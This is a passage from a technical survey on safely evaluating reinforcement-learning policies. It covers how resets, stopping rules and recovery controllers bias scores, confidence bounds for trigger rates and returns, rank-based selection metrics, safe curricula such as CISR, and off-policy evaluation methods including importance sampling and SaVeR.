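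These figures hold only if the policy stays fixed throughout the test and the runs start from the same distribution of states as in actual use. The tester must also allow for testing many policies during training. If twenty policies each have a trigger rate of 1 per cent, about one of them will get through 300 runs without a trigger by luck. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5 per cent, the tester can allow each policy only a 0.25 per cent chance of error. A clean record of 300 runs then supports a limit on the trigger rate of about 2 per cent instead of 1.

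### Sampling error in the reward

An average return has a sampling error as well as the systematic error p·(W_0 − W). Over 300 runs of the clumsy policy, two standard errors are about 0.20 with resets, 0.32 with stopping and 2.2 with the per-run penalty. The penalty makes the score much noisier because each trigger moves a run from 6 to −36. With resets, the tester would typically report about 5.46 ± 0.20 for a policy worth 4.2. More runs reduce only the sampling error, so a longer test would still give about 5.46.

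Standard errors are approximate, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a guaranteed margin when every return lies in a known range of width R. With 95 per cent confidence, the true mean is no more than R·√(ln 20/(2n)) below the average of n observed returns. For R = 6 and n = 300, this margin is 0.42. If no later reward can be negative, a stopping average of 4.2 supports the claim that the policy is worth at least 3.78 in M.

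For rare events, Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound than the exact calculation. For 300 runs without a trigger, it gives an upper bound of 7.1 per cent on the trigger rate.

Observing no triggers also limits the systematic error in the reward. If p is below 0.01 and later rewards lie between 0 and 6, then p·(W_0 − W) is between −0.06 and 0.06. After 300 runs without a trigger, sampling error is therefore the larger concern, and the choice between resetting and stopping makes little difference. Each of these two limits holds with 95 per cent confidence, so both hold with at least 90 per cent confidence.

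### Ending runs at unknown states

Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, apply the stopping rule to a model that the agent learns, not to a physical test. E⁴ treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate its rewards, costs and transitions accurately. They then define a copy of the environment in which any move to an unknown state ends the episode, with no further reward or cost.

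Every policy's value in this copy is no higher than its value in the original, because rewards can't be negative and the only change is that some episodes end earlier. Unknown states therefore have the same role as trigger states in the stopping design, and the estimate is conservative for an unfinished policy as well as an optimal one. *MOReL* (2020), a method for learning from recorded data, has a similar theorem that relates the value of any policy in the original environment to its value in a pessimistic copy. *MOReL* uses a "hitting time", the moment when the policy first takes an action from a given set, much as the formula above splits an episode at its first trigger.

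The same copy underestimates costs, because ending the episode also removes all later costs. If the ledge were an unknown state, the clumsy policy would appear never to fall. Bossens and Bishop use a second copy for unknown states, in which every step has the highest possible cost. They also assume the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. The agent may explore unknown states only while an escape policy could still return it to known states within the budget. Counting every trigger as a fall is a simpler version of the same precaution.

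The estimates for known states still contain errors, so the agent plans with a cost budget reduced by 2ε. One ε covers errors in the model and the other covers costs beyond the planning horizon. Bossens and Bishop count a state as known only after a number of visits proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error takes sixteen times as many visits. Halving the sampling error in a direct test of a single policy takes only four times as many runs, but the model can evaluate any policy in the known states.

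### Learning from rescued runs

Rescues also distort training, because ordinary policy-gradient methods adjust a policy as if it had chosen every recorded action, including those another controller chose during a rescue. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) corrects this for robots whose recovery policy takes over outside a safe region and steers them back towards a stable posture.

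The correction follows from the probability of a run, which is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions, the recovery policy's actions and the environment's transitions. Only the probabilities of the agent's actions depend on the parameters being trained, so only they contribute to the gradient. SafeExplorer therefore leaves recovery steps out of the gradient terms but still counts the rewards that follow them. The usual alternative, importance sampling, reweights each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. This ratio does not exist when the recovery policy is deterministic.

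The corrected gradient is unbiased for the return with recovery, which corresponds to V_{M_0}(π), but not for the return the agent would earn alone. It fixes an error in learning but not the error in evaluation. In the two-route example, an agent following this gradient would prefer the clumsy short route, worth 5.46 in M_0, to the long route, worth 5.

Daneshmand and colleagues measured both returns in simulation, which gives some idea of how large the error can be. The figures are averages over ten training runs per robot, taken from the last fifth of training. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner, Ant is a four-legged one, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot.

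| Robot | Return with recovery | Return alone | Difference | Share of steps under recovery | Falls per episode alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | −6 | 0.000 | 0.12 |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 584 | 0.048 | 0.39 |

For Go1, the return with recovery overestimates the agent's return alone by 12 per cent. The difference between the two returns was about 1,750 earlier in training, when the safe region was still small. For the other two robots in the table, the error had almost disappeared by the end of training because the agents hardly ever needed recovery. On a fourth robot, Walker2D, the trained policy's return alone was less than half its return with recovery.

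The Ant figures also show why a tester should count episodes with a trigger instead of the share of time under recovery. That share rounds to zero, even though the agent alone falls in about one in eight episodes. An episode can last 1,000 steps, so if the agent leaves the safe region for one step in 12 per cent of episodes, it is outside for only about 0.01 per cent of all steps.

Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the two discounted returns differ by at most 2r_max·β/(1 − γ)². Here r_max is the largest absolute reward per step, and β is the discounted share of time that the agent would spend outside the safe region if nothing intervened. The bound is very loose. For Go1, they measured β at 0.032 with recovery switched off, which gives a bound of 6,400, but the actual difference was 585. A tester can't measure β directly from training runs because recovery is always on. They tried to bound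 β using the share of steps under recovery, but the resulting limit was above 1, which is useless because β can't exceed 1 anyway.

Splitting each run at its first exit from the safe region gives a bound on the error, although Daneshmand and colleagues do not derive it. Up to that exit, runs with and without recovery have the same probabilities. After an exit at step t, the discounted returns can differ by at most γ^t·2r_max/(1 − γ). The expected returns therefore differ by at most 2r_max/(1 − γ) times the average of γ^t over all runs, with runs that never leave the region counting as zero. A tester can estimate this average with recovery switched on. The bound is still loose for a policy that leaves the region early in most runs, but it approaches zero as exits become rare.

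## When the estimates can guide training

Whether a test in M_0 is informative depends on what the tester has to decide, because a score more than a point too high can still lead to the right decision, and a small error can lead to the wrong one. During training, the tester usually has to decide which of two policies is better, whether the agent has improved since the last test, or whether a policy is worth at least some minimum.

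The table shows the two-route example under four test designs. The last two policies take the short route but slip with probability 0.3 (the clumsy policy from the previous section) and 0.5. For the wide trigger zone, suppose each route has a halfway point that triggers the safeguard and ends the run. In the last column, any policy that exceeds τ_0 = 0.05 scores −36, and the others keep their reset score.

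| Policy | Value in M | Soft reset | Stop at the ledge | Stop in a wide zone | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Always short | 5.4 | 5.94 | 5.4 | 0 | −36 |
| Slips with probability 0.3 | 4.2 | 5.46 | 4.2 | 0 | −36 |
| Slips with probability 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 | −36 |

### Ranking two policies

With a soft reset, the clumsy policy scores 5.46 and the long route 5, although the clumsy policy's value in M is only 4.2. A teacher that keeps the higher-scoring policy loses 0.8 per episode and replaces an agent that never falls with one that falls in 30 per cent of episodes.

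A tester can avoid this mistake by putting bounds on the errors. Suppose that the score of π_1 is within b_1 of its value in M, and the score of π_2 is within b_2. If

V̂(π_1) − V̂(π_2) > b_1 + b_2,

then π_1 is better in M, because the two errors together are too small to account for the difference. The systematic error of a reset score is p·(W_0 − W), so b is at most 6p when the agent can earn between 0 and 6 after a trigger.

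The long route never triggers the safeguard, so its bound is 0. The clumsy policy has a bound of 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. Their scores differ by only 0.46, so their order remains uncertain. "Always short" passes the test against the long route because the difference is 0.94 and the bound is 0.6. Allowing two standard errors for 300 runs, in both the score and p, raises the bound to about 0.88, which is still below 0.94. This shows only which policy earns more. At κ = 0.05, "always short" is infeasible, and the tester has to check that separately from the trigger rate.

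No scoring rule can determine from the test data whether the clumsy policy is better than the long route. The long route has a value of 5, and the previous section showed that the test data are the same whether the clumsy policy's value is 4.2 or 5.1.

The test can also be stricter than necessary. If two policies reach trigger states equally often and fare equally well afterwards, their errors are the same, and even a small difference in score ranks them correctly. But the tester can compare only the trigger rates, because the test doesn't show how each policy would have fared without the safeguard.

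In practice, too, good performance in one setting may not carry over to another. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a benchmark in which agents train for 100,000 steps or more between resets. Agents with higher average reward during this training did not necessarily get higher returns in ordinary episodes from the usual starting states.

### Measuring progress

Write e_n for the error in the score of the n-th policy. Then

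V̂(π_n) − V̂(π_{n−1}) = V_M(π_n) − V_M(π_{n−1}) + (e_n − e_{n−1}).

Measured progress equals true progress only if the error stays constant, and in the two-route example it doesn't. An agent that takes the short route and slips with probability q is worth 6(1 − q) in M and scores 6(1 − q²) with a soft reset. Suppose training reduces q in equal steps:

| Slip probability | True progress | Measured progress |
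|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.92 |
| 0.7 to 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 to 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.48 |

The test correctly shows an improvement at every step, but it gets the sizes of the improvements wrong. A teacher that credits each stage with its measured progress would give the first stage four times as much credit as the last. The total improvement of 4.8 is correct only because the error happens to be 0.54 at both the start and the end.

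This distortion matters most when a tester is deciding whether to stop training. If q falls from 0.1 to 0, the policy's value rises by 0.6 but its score rises by only 0.06. The tester could easily conclude from the small rise in score that learning has ended.

The method of Daneshmand and colleagues is designed to expand the safe region during training. As the region grows, the error shrinks, because the returns with and without recovery move closer together. If recovery raises the return, progress measured with recovery switched on therefore understates the agent's own progress.

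Changing the test between stages can also make a policy seem to improve or get worse when it hasn't changed. For example, if the teacher tests the clumsy policy first with a soft reset and then with a rule that stops the run, its score drops from 5.46 to 4.2. Using one fixed M_0 throughout avoids this problem.

A fixed penalty for infeasibility can hide progress completely. With a soft reset, the agent makes q + q² trigger visits per episode, so its policy is infeasible at τ_0 = 0.05 until q falls below about 0.048. As q falls from 0.9 to 0.05, the policy's value in M rises from 0.6 to 5.7, but its score stays at −36. At q = 0.04 the score jumps to 5.99. While the policy remains infeasible, a teacher that relies on this score cannot tell whether a training stage has improved it.

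If the penalty applies to each run instead of each policy, the score is 6 − 42q. Progress is then visible, but at seven times its true size. "Always short" also scores 1.8 under this rule, below the long route's 5, so the ranking is wrong even when κ is loose enough to allow the short route. Reporting the trigger rate alongside an unpenalised score is simpler. In this example, the rate falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.05 while the policy-level penalty does not change.

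### Certifying a minimum value

The tester needs only a lower bound to certify that a policy is worth at least some minimum. In the previous section, 300 runs of the clumsy policy with stopping gave a lower bound of 3.78 when no later reward could be negative. This is enough to certify a minimum of 3.5 but not 4. Subtracting the same sampling margin from the reset score would give 5.04 and appear to certify a minimum of 5, although the policy is worth less than that.

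A score that is much too low can still be useful for certification. If the tester uses the stopping score and half of all ledge visits would have reached the goal, the certificate is weaker than it could be but still true. But the same underestimate could reverse a ranking of policies.

As with trigger rates, the margin must be wider if the tester chooses among many policies. For twenty policies with 300 runs each, dividing the 5 per cent chance of error equally among them raises the margin from 0.42 to 0.60, which lowers the clumsy policy's lower bound to 3.60.

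The same applies to safety certificates. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an expected cost is an average over infinitely many runs, so an experiment can only estimate it. The paper's theoretical guarantee gives a single probability that every policy the algorithm selects meets the cost limit. Separate guarantees for each policy would be weaker, because the chances of error add up across policies.

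With the wide trigger zone, the tester learns almost nothing about reward. Every run stops halfway, so every policy scores zero and has a trigger rate of 1. A policy's true value could be anywhere between 0 and 6, so the certificate "worth at least 0" is correct but useless, and the scores can't be used to rank policies. Resetting the agent instead of stopping the run doesn't help, because the agent still never gets past the halfway point. Proposition 2 permits a trigger zone this wide, so it doesn't ensure that a perfectly safe test will provide useful information about reward.

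### Rank correlation and regret

With more than two policies, one way to judge a test is to compare the order of its scores with the true order. Spearman's rank correlation does this by ranking the policies once by score and once by true value, then computing the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The other common measure is regret, the value lost by picking the policy with the highest score:

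regret = V_M(best policy) − V_M(top-scored policy).

*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on choosing policies for healthcare from recorded data, uses both. It leaves out the size of the estimation errors because selecting a policy requires only that the scores rank the candidates well.

Rank correlation and regret can disagree sharply. For the four policies in the first table, the soft reset swaps the long route and the clumsy policy and ranks the rest correctly. The rank correlation is 0.8, and the regret is zero because "always short" is correctly in first place. A second set has ten policies: the long route, the clumsy policy, and eight others that take the short route and slip with different probabilities of at least 0.5. The soft reset again makes only one swap, so the correlation is 0.99, but it swaps the top two policies, so the regret is 0.8.

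Spearman's correlation also doesn't account for how much the true performance of swapped policies differs. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which compares simulated and real tests of robot policies, therefore adds the mean maximum rank violation. This metric takes the largest true performance difference between each policy and any policy ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. In the example with ten policies, the long route and the clumsy policy each contribute 0.8 and the others contribute 0, so the result is 0.16.

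Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates how much regret each of these statistics allows in the worst case. If v is the mean maximum rank violation of K policies on one task, and no two policies tie for the top score, the regret is at most Kv/2. Here the bound is 10 × 0.16/2 = 0.8, which equals the true regret. Correlations give much weaker guarantees. With fifteen or more policies, a Pearson correlation of 0.9 doesn't rule out even the largest possible regret.

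Viola examined 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation. None of them guaranteed that picking the top-scored policy for each task would come within five percentage points of the best success rate. Even with the highest correlation, 0.995, the success rate could be as much as 14.4 points below the best. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. But a high correlation alone is not enough reason to trust that the policy that scores best in a test environment is a good choice.

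The tester also needs a rule for breaking ties. *RACE* (2026), a method for choosing among saved versions of a robot policy, selects the earliest version with the top score. If all versions get the same fixed penalty, this rule picks the least trained one. Viola instead assumes that the tester picks the worst of the tied policies.

Shortlisting several policies and testing those properly can lower the regret. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measures this with "regret @ k", the difference between the best policy overall and the best of the k policies with the highest scores. In the example with ten policies, a shortlist of two reduces the regret to zero. But the second round of tests would take place in M, where the clumsy policy falls in 30 per cent of runs, so the tester should first remove any policy whose trigger rate is above κ.

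All these statistics require the policies' true values, which *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* obtains by running the policies in the actual environment. A tester who built M_0 to avoid doing that can compute the statistics only in a simulator or for policies already known to be safe. Safe policies are a misleading sample because they seldom trigger the safeguard. Their scores in M_0 nearly equal their values in M, so the correlation will be high even if the scores for careless policies are very inaccurate.

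### What the CISR experiments tested

Experiments by Turchetta and colleagues provide some evidence that imperfect estimates can guide training. On Frozen Lake, a 10 × 10 map of tiles, the teacher could use three safeguards and switch between them at most twice. A curriculum therefore had seven settings: three safeguards and, for each of the two switches, one threshold for return and one for interventions.

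The teacher tried ten random curricula and then twenty chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. It trained one new agent with each curriculum, then ten more with the best one. Turchetta and colleagues repeated the whole search with three random seeds. Agents trained with the best curricula reached the goal in 96.0 per cent of episodes in M and, like all agents with a safeguard, never failed during training. Agents without a safeguard reached the goal in 76.8 per cent of episodes and failed about 3,076 times each during training.

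Lunar Lander was noisier, so each curriculum in the search trained ten agents instead of one. The teacher had two safeguards, the narrow and wide funnels, and could switch once. The main results, each averaged over ten new agents, were:

| Curriculum | Return in M | Successful landings | Failed landings | Failures in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 233.8 | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Narrow funnel only | 183.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
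| Wide funnel only | 210.6 | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| No safeguard | 236.3 | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The optimised curriculum gave almost the same return as unprotected training, with about 770 times fewer training failures. Over three repetitions of the search, its average return was slightly higher, 236 against 225. The curriculum also worked for agents it was not designed for. With noisy position sensors, agents trained under it landed successfully 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for those trained under the better single funnel. For agents with a smaller neural network, the figures were 92.2 and 83.3 per cent.

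The teacher tested agents in each stage's own environment and finally in M, but never in a separate M_0, so these experiments can't show how well a fixed M_0 ranks policies.

The stage tests only had to show when an agent was ready to move on, which is easier than ranking arbitrary policies. For this purpose, it is enough that scores rise as agents improve. The search chose the thresholds according to the final return in M, so if a soft reset inflates the score, the search can compensate by choosing a higher threshold. In the two-route example, moving on at a score of 5.46 is the same as moving on when the agent slips at most 30 per cent of the time, provided that the agent keeps to the short route.

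The final tests in M would have been harmful outside a simulator. On Lunar Lander, Turchetta and colleagues ran the trained agents in M for 200,000 steps. A trained agent usually lands in 150 to 250 steps. If each agent ran for the full 200,000 steps, it made about 900 attempts and, at a failure rate of 10.5 per cent, failed about 95 times. If the ten agents split the steps between them, each still failed about ten times, several times as often as during training.

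The search also causes training failures that the main tables leave out, as one NeurIPS reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues noted. On Lunar Lander, it tried 14 curricula with ten agents each. If these 140 agents each failed between 1.0 and 3.4 times in training, like the agents under a single funnel, the search caused between 140 and 480 failures. That is well below the total for one unprotected agent, but far more than the 1.6 in the table. These failures are easier to justify if the resulting curriculum is then used to train many agents.

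The same reviewer doubted that the search was necessary because, with only one or two switches, a simple rule such as switching at regular intervals might do just as well. Turchetta and colleagues responded with further results, but the reviewer still wanted to know whether a large share of the possible curricula would have worked.

### Fixed schedules in the re-implementation

Sextro and Loos tested two simple schedules that need no estimates during training. "Back" always returns the agent a fixed number of steps after a trigger. "Incremental" returns it further as training goes on. "Bandit" is an older method that learns a curriculum from a single agent as it trains, rather than from a series of agents. The table gives success rates in per cent.

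| Curriculum | Frozen Lake, Turchetta and colleagues | Frozen Lake, Sextro and Loos | Larger map, Sextro and Loos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back | not tested | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| Incremental | not tested | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Optimised | 96.0 | 74.3 | 87.9 |
| Soft reset, one tile from danger | 85.0 | 82.0 | 59.7 |
| Bandit | 57.4 | 65.9 | 39.8 |
| Hard reset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No safeguard | 76.8 | 64.1 | 74.1 |

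The optimised curriculum did worse than Back on both maps. On Frozen Lake, it also did worse than a single soft reset, the opposite of the original result. The re-implementation used ten agents per curriculum and gave no error ranges, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, its results give some support to the reviewer's doubt, suggesting that a teacher may gain little from measuring the agent's progress on these maps.

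The simple schedules also needed some tuning. Sextro and Loos tried resets of one to nine steps for Back and kept the best, which was six steps on Frozen Lake and eight on the larger map. Someone using Back on a new task would have to find that number by training several agents and using the estimates to compare them, even though Back doesn't need the estimates during training.

The two-tile trigger zone that could block the task on the larger map is a practical example of the wide-zone problem, because you couldn't tell a good policy from a poor one by their scores on such a test. Sextro and Loos recommend a smaller zone in these cases, even if it allows some failures.

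### Performance and cost in later curricula

Later curricula for constrained problems also use measured return and cost, but most collect them without a safeguard. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) starts with a loose cost limit and tightens it during training. Its static versions follow a fixed timetable. The dynamic version compares average return and cost over the latest block of episodes with the averages for the previous block. If neither has changed by more than 10 per cent, it treats the policy as settled. It then tightens the limit if the policy meets the current one, or adds randomness to the policy if it doesn't.

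Two small grid problems show when measurement helps. In one, the agent had to cross five tiles of cold river, and the limit was five. Agents trained with ordinary algorithms learned to stay at the start, while those trained with any of the static schedules learned to cross. In the other, the limit was one river tile, so the agent had to walk around. The static schedules ended with policies that broke the limit, because they kept tightening it whether or not the agent had adapted, but agents trained with the dynamic version learned the safe path.

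On three harder simulated tasks, the dynamic version also had the highest returns, 40 to 900 per cent above one standard algorithm and 15 to 80 per cent above another. The second algorithm often broke the final limit, with or without a curriculum.

These averages come from runs without rescues, so they don't have the systematic error of a reset score. The 10 per cent rule could fail badly if applied to reset scores. When the slip probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the reset score rises by only 9 per cent, so the policy would count as settled even though its value in M rises by 29 per cent.

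However, every violation in these runs is real. Shperberg and colleagues therefore assume a safe training period or an accurate simulator. They also show how to budget for violations when the limit follows a fixed schedule. If the limit falls in a straight line from 0.25 to 0.05 falls per episode over 1,000 episodes, the budget is 150 falls plus an allowance for the learning algorithm overshooting the limits. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a similar schedule that starts from the agent's current cost and moves smoothly towards the final limit, so it also accepts violations early in training.

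*Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) presents SCG, a method that changes the task instead of the limit. SCG records the return and cost of each run and its task, such as reaching a goal in a particular place. It first favours tasks with low cost, then tasks with high return, and finally moves towards the target tasks while requiring both low cost and high return.

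The cost measurements are essential. An earlier method that used only return placed early goals in or beyond hazardous areas, where the agent could earn a high return by driving through the hazard. In three simulated navigation problems, SCG's final policies had zero cost and the highest success rates. Among the methods whose final policies did equally well, SCG also had the lowest total excess cost during training. When Koprulu and colleagues removed the first, safety-oriented phase in one of these problems, several training runs produced unsafe final policies. SCG makes violations rarer, but it doesn't intervene during a run or guarantee a limit on the total.

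Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, train agents on a sequence of seven increasingly hazardous tasks. An agent moves on after a set number of training periods in which it completes the task and its expected cost stays below a threshold, which the designer can set above or below the actual cost limit. With one widely used algorithm, this method led to less total excess cost than either a fixed timetable or training on the target task from the start, but also to a slightly lower return. A strict condition for moving on can stop training, just as a bad estimate can. With two other algorithms, many agents never met the condition and so never reached the target task.

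Toonen and Simão also tested the agents on the target task throughout training, running five episodes after every ten training periods. Over 3,000 periods, this adds up to 1,500 test episodes, many of them before the agent was ready. Outside a simulator, these tests would expose the agent to the hazards that the curriculum postpones.

*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) addresses tasks where a run earns no reward if it exceeds its cost budget. If an agent early in training always exceeds the budget, every run scores zero and the agent has nothing to learn from, much as a fixed penalty hides early progress. The paper's teacher algorithm therefore runs the current policy several times and searches for the budget closest to the final one at which the average score still reaches a chosen threshold. The search needs no extra runs because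 the teacher can re-score the same ones at every budget.

But the runs themselves have no safeguard. In one of their applications, the budget limits how many words or word fragments a language model may use to solve a mathematics problem, so going over it wastes only computing time. For a robot with a budget for collisions, the same measurements would require actual collisions.

Other methods measure return in one environment and safety in another. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) measures return and success without the expert who can take over, and separately measures how many runs need the expert at least once. The measurement of how many runs need the expert corresponds to p and is safe to collect if the expert is reliable. The return and success measurements avoid the error caused by rescues, but only because the agent runs unprotected.

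The intervention rate is a useful sign of progress only while the rule for intervening stays the same. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a control loop steers the rate towards a reference value, such as 5 or 1 per cent. The rate fell during training in simulated traffic, but with such a loop this may reflect a more permissive teacher as well as a better student. To separate the two, a tester would have to run each version of the student under the same fixed safeguard.

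## Other ways to test a policy safely

A stricter environment needs a safeguard that detects danger in time to undo it. When nobody can build one, or when its interventions distort the score too much for the decision at hand, the tester can reweight data from a policy already known to be safe, design a better policy for collecting data, evaluate the policy in a cautious model learned from experience, or use a simulator.

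### Reweighting data from another policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from episodes collected with another. Call the policy under evaluation π and the one that collected the data μ. The tester needs a record of the states, actions and rewards in each episode, and the probability with which μ chose each action. Importance sampling multiplies the return G of each episode by a weight w and averages the results over n episodes:

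V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σ w_i · G_i,

where w is the product of π(a | s) / μ(a | s) over all the steps of the episode. An episode that π would produce twice as often as μ therefore counts double. The tester does not need the transition probabilities, because they are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio. The estimate is correct on average if μ sometimes takes every action that π might take, a condition called coverage.

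Suppose κ = 0.05 in the two-route example, so the tester may run the coin toss but not "always short". Episodes on the long route get a weight of 0, since "always short" would never produce them, and episodes on the short route get a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The weighted return is 12 in 45 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest, so it averages 5.4, which is the correct expected return for "always short".

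However, the weights make the estimate much noisier. The standard deviation of a weighted return is about 6, compared with 1.8 for a direct test, so the tester needs about 890 episodes to match the precision of 81 direct ones. Each episode is half as risky, but the whole test causes about 45 falls instead of eight.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n removes most of this noise. In the example, this self-normalised estimate is the average return of the episodes that took the short route. It needs about 162 episodes and eight falls, the same number of falls as the direct test. Reweighting can spread the harm over more episodes, but the data must still include slips to show how often they happen. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives a lower bound on a policy's value from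 this estimate for one-step decisions. In the paper's experiments, the bound gave tighter intervals and better choices of policy than its main competitors.

If the data come from "always long", coverage fails completely. Every weight is zero, so the ordinary estimate for "always short" is 0 and the self-normalised one is 0/0. When no reward is negative, missing coverage can only make the reward estimate too low. But it also makes the cost estimate too low, which is far more dangerous. With these data, the estimated fall rate for "always short" is zero.

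Long episodes can also give the estimate high variance. If π always takes an action that μ takes half the time, about one episode in a million matches π for 20 steps, and that episode gets a weight of about a million. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the variance can be unbounded when the horizon is infinite. A common improvement, the per-decision estimator, weights each reward only by the ratios up to the step where it arrives, because later actions cannot affect it. This lowers the variance and keeps the estimate unbiased. Another improvement, the doubly robust estimator, adds a learned model of the environment and is unbiased if either the model or the record of μ's action probabilities is correct.

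### Lower bounds and policy updates

An average this noisy is a poor basis for deployment. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead compute a lower bound that the policy's expected return exceeds with a chosen probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes two main ways to get such a bound. A concentration inequality, such as Hoeffding's, holds without approximation. A t-test gives a tighter bound but assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed, which can be badly wrong when a few episodes have very large weights.

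If 300 coin-toss episodes have an average weighted return of 5.4, the lower bound for "always short" at 95 per cent confidence is 4.55 with Hoeffding's inequality and about 4.83 with the t-test. Both bounds are below the long route's return of 5, so neither is enough to conclude that "always short" is better. Reaching that conclusion would take about 1,350 episodes with Hoeffding's inequality or 600 with the t-test. If μ took the short route only 5 per cent of the time, weighted returns could reach 120, and the Hoeffding margin for 300 episodes would be 8.5, which is larger than the return any policy can achieve.

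Thomas and his co-authors use an inequality designed for such widely spread returns. Even so, *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) says the inequality needs a prohibitive amount of data in fields such as robotics, where data are scarce. Bootstrapping resamples the recorded episodes many times to see how much the estimate varies. It needs less data, but its confidence bounds are only approximate.

An algorithm can use these bounds to decide whether to accept a new policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, the user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum is then at most δ. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the same idea to a driving agent. It uses importance sampling and a bootstrap on data from the current policy to compute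 a lower bound on the candidate's performance.

The guarantee weakens when a tester repeats the procedure during training. The original paper stated that the chance of accepting any bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ, or 1 if that is smaller. At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after twenty rounds and so guarantees nothing. Dividing the 5 per cent among those twenty rounds, as with trigger rates, doubles the number of episodes that Hoeffding's inequality requires in each round.

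A tester can bound costs in the same way, using an upper limit instead of a lower one. But these bounds are valid only with coverage, so the tester can't use them to detect that a dangerous action is missing from the data. The tester has to check separately how often μ took the actions that π is most likely to take.

### SaVeR

When existing data are inadequate, the tester can choose a policy for collecting more, but informative actions are often dangerous. To estimate a one-step policy's value with the least error, the tester should take each action with a frequency proportional to π(a)·σ(a), where σ(a) is the standard deviation of the action's reward. The long route always returns 5, so its σ is zero and one trial is enough. The short route returns 6 or 0 because of slips, so the tester should spend almost every trial there to evaluate the coin-toss policy most precisely.

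Mukherjee and colleagues' SaVeR algorithm balances this against a safety requirement. The tester knows a safe baseline policy and its expected "constraint value", a quantity that should stay high, such as revenue. After every episode, the total expected constraint value so far must be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's expected total. In the two-route example, suppose the constraint value is 1 for an episode without a fall and 0 otherwise. The baseline "always long" has a value of 1 per episode, so α = 0.05 allows an average of 0.05 falls per episode.

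SaVeR keeps a cautious estimate of how far the total is above the requirement, called the safety budget:

1. If the budget is negative, it runs the baseline.
2. If the budget is not negative, it spends the early part of the test, up to episode √K of K, exploring to learn the constraint values.
3. After that, it runs a policy that reduces the error of the estimate as fast as possible, based on the reward variances measured so far.

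If we ignore the margins for uncertainty, each long-route episode adds 0.05 to the budget and each short-route episode uses 0.05. The tester can therefore take the short route half the time. Because the requirement covers only the running total, they could also take the long route 100 times and then the short route 100 times, with about ten falls.

Mukherjee and colleagues measure efficiency by comparing the mean squared error with that of an "oracle", an ideal method that is given the reward variances in advance. With n samples, the error shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the gap between SaVeR's error and a safe oracle's shrinks as 1/n^{3/2}. Ignoring logarithmic factors, four times as many samples cut this gap to an eighth. Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that no method can make the gap shrink at a faster rate.

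The proof covers tree-structured problems, in which only one path leads to each state. It assumes that the tester knows the transition probabilities, that n is sufficiently large and that safety does not interfere too much with data collection. The counterexample has three actions, the first of which is the baseline. Their constraint values are 0.5, 0.5 + α and 0, and their reward variances are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.25. If the policy under evaluation takes all three equally often, the best unconstrained method uses 89 per cent of its trials on the third action. But with α = 0.1, each trial of the third action must be offset by three trials of the second or nine of the baseline, so the third action gets at most a quarter of the trials. The safe method's error stays several times larger than the unconstrained method's, however long the test lasts.

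In simulations, SaVeR had lower error than a method that ran the policy under evaluation whenever the budget allowed and the baseline otherwise. This held for an 11-action problem, a 30-action problem built from film ratings, a 15-state tree and a 4 × 4 grid. The grid is not a tree, so the theorem does not apply to it. All the methods met the safety requirement.

### The least noisy policy within a cost limit

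SaVeR limits harm relative to a safe baseline. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, limit it relative to the policy under evaluation. They look for the data-collecting policy μ with the lowest variance for the per-decision estimator, subject to

expected cost of μ ≤ (1 + ε) · expected cost of π.

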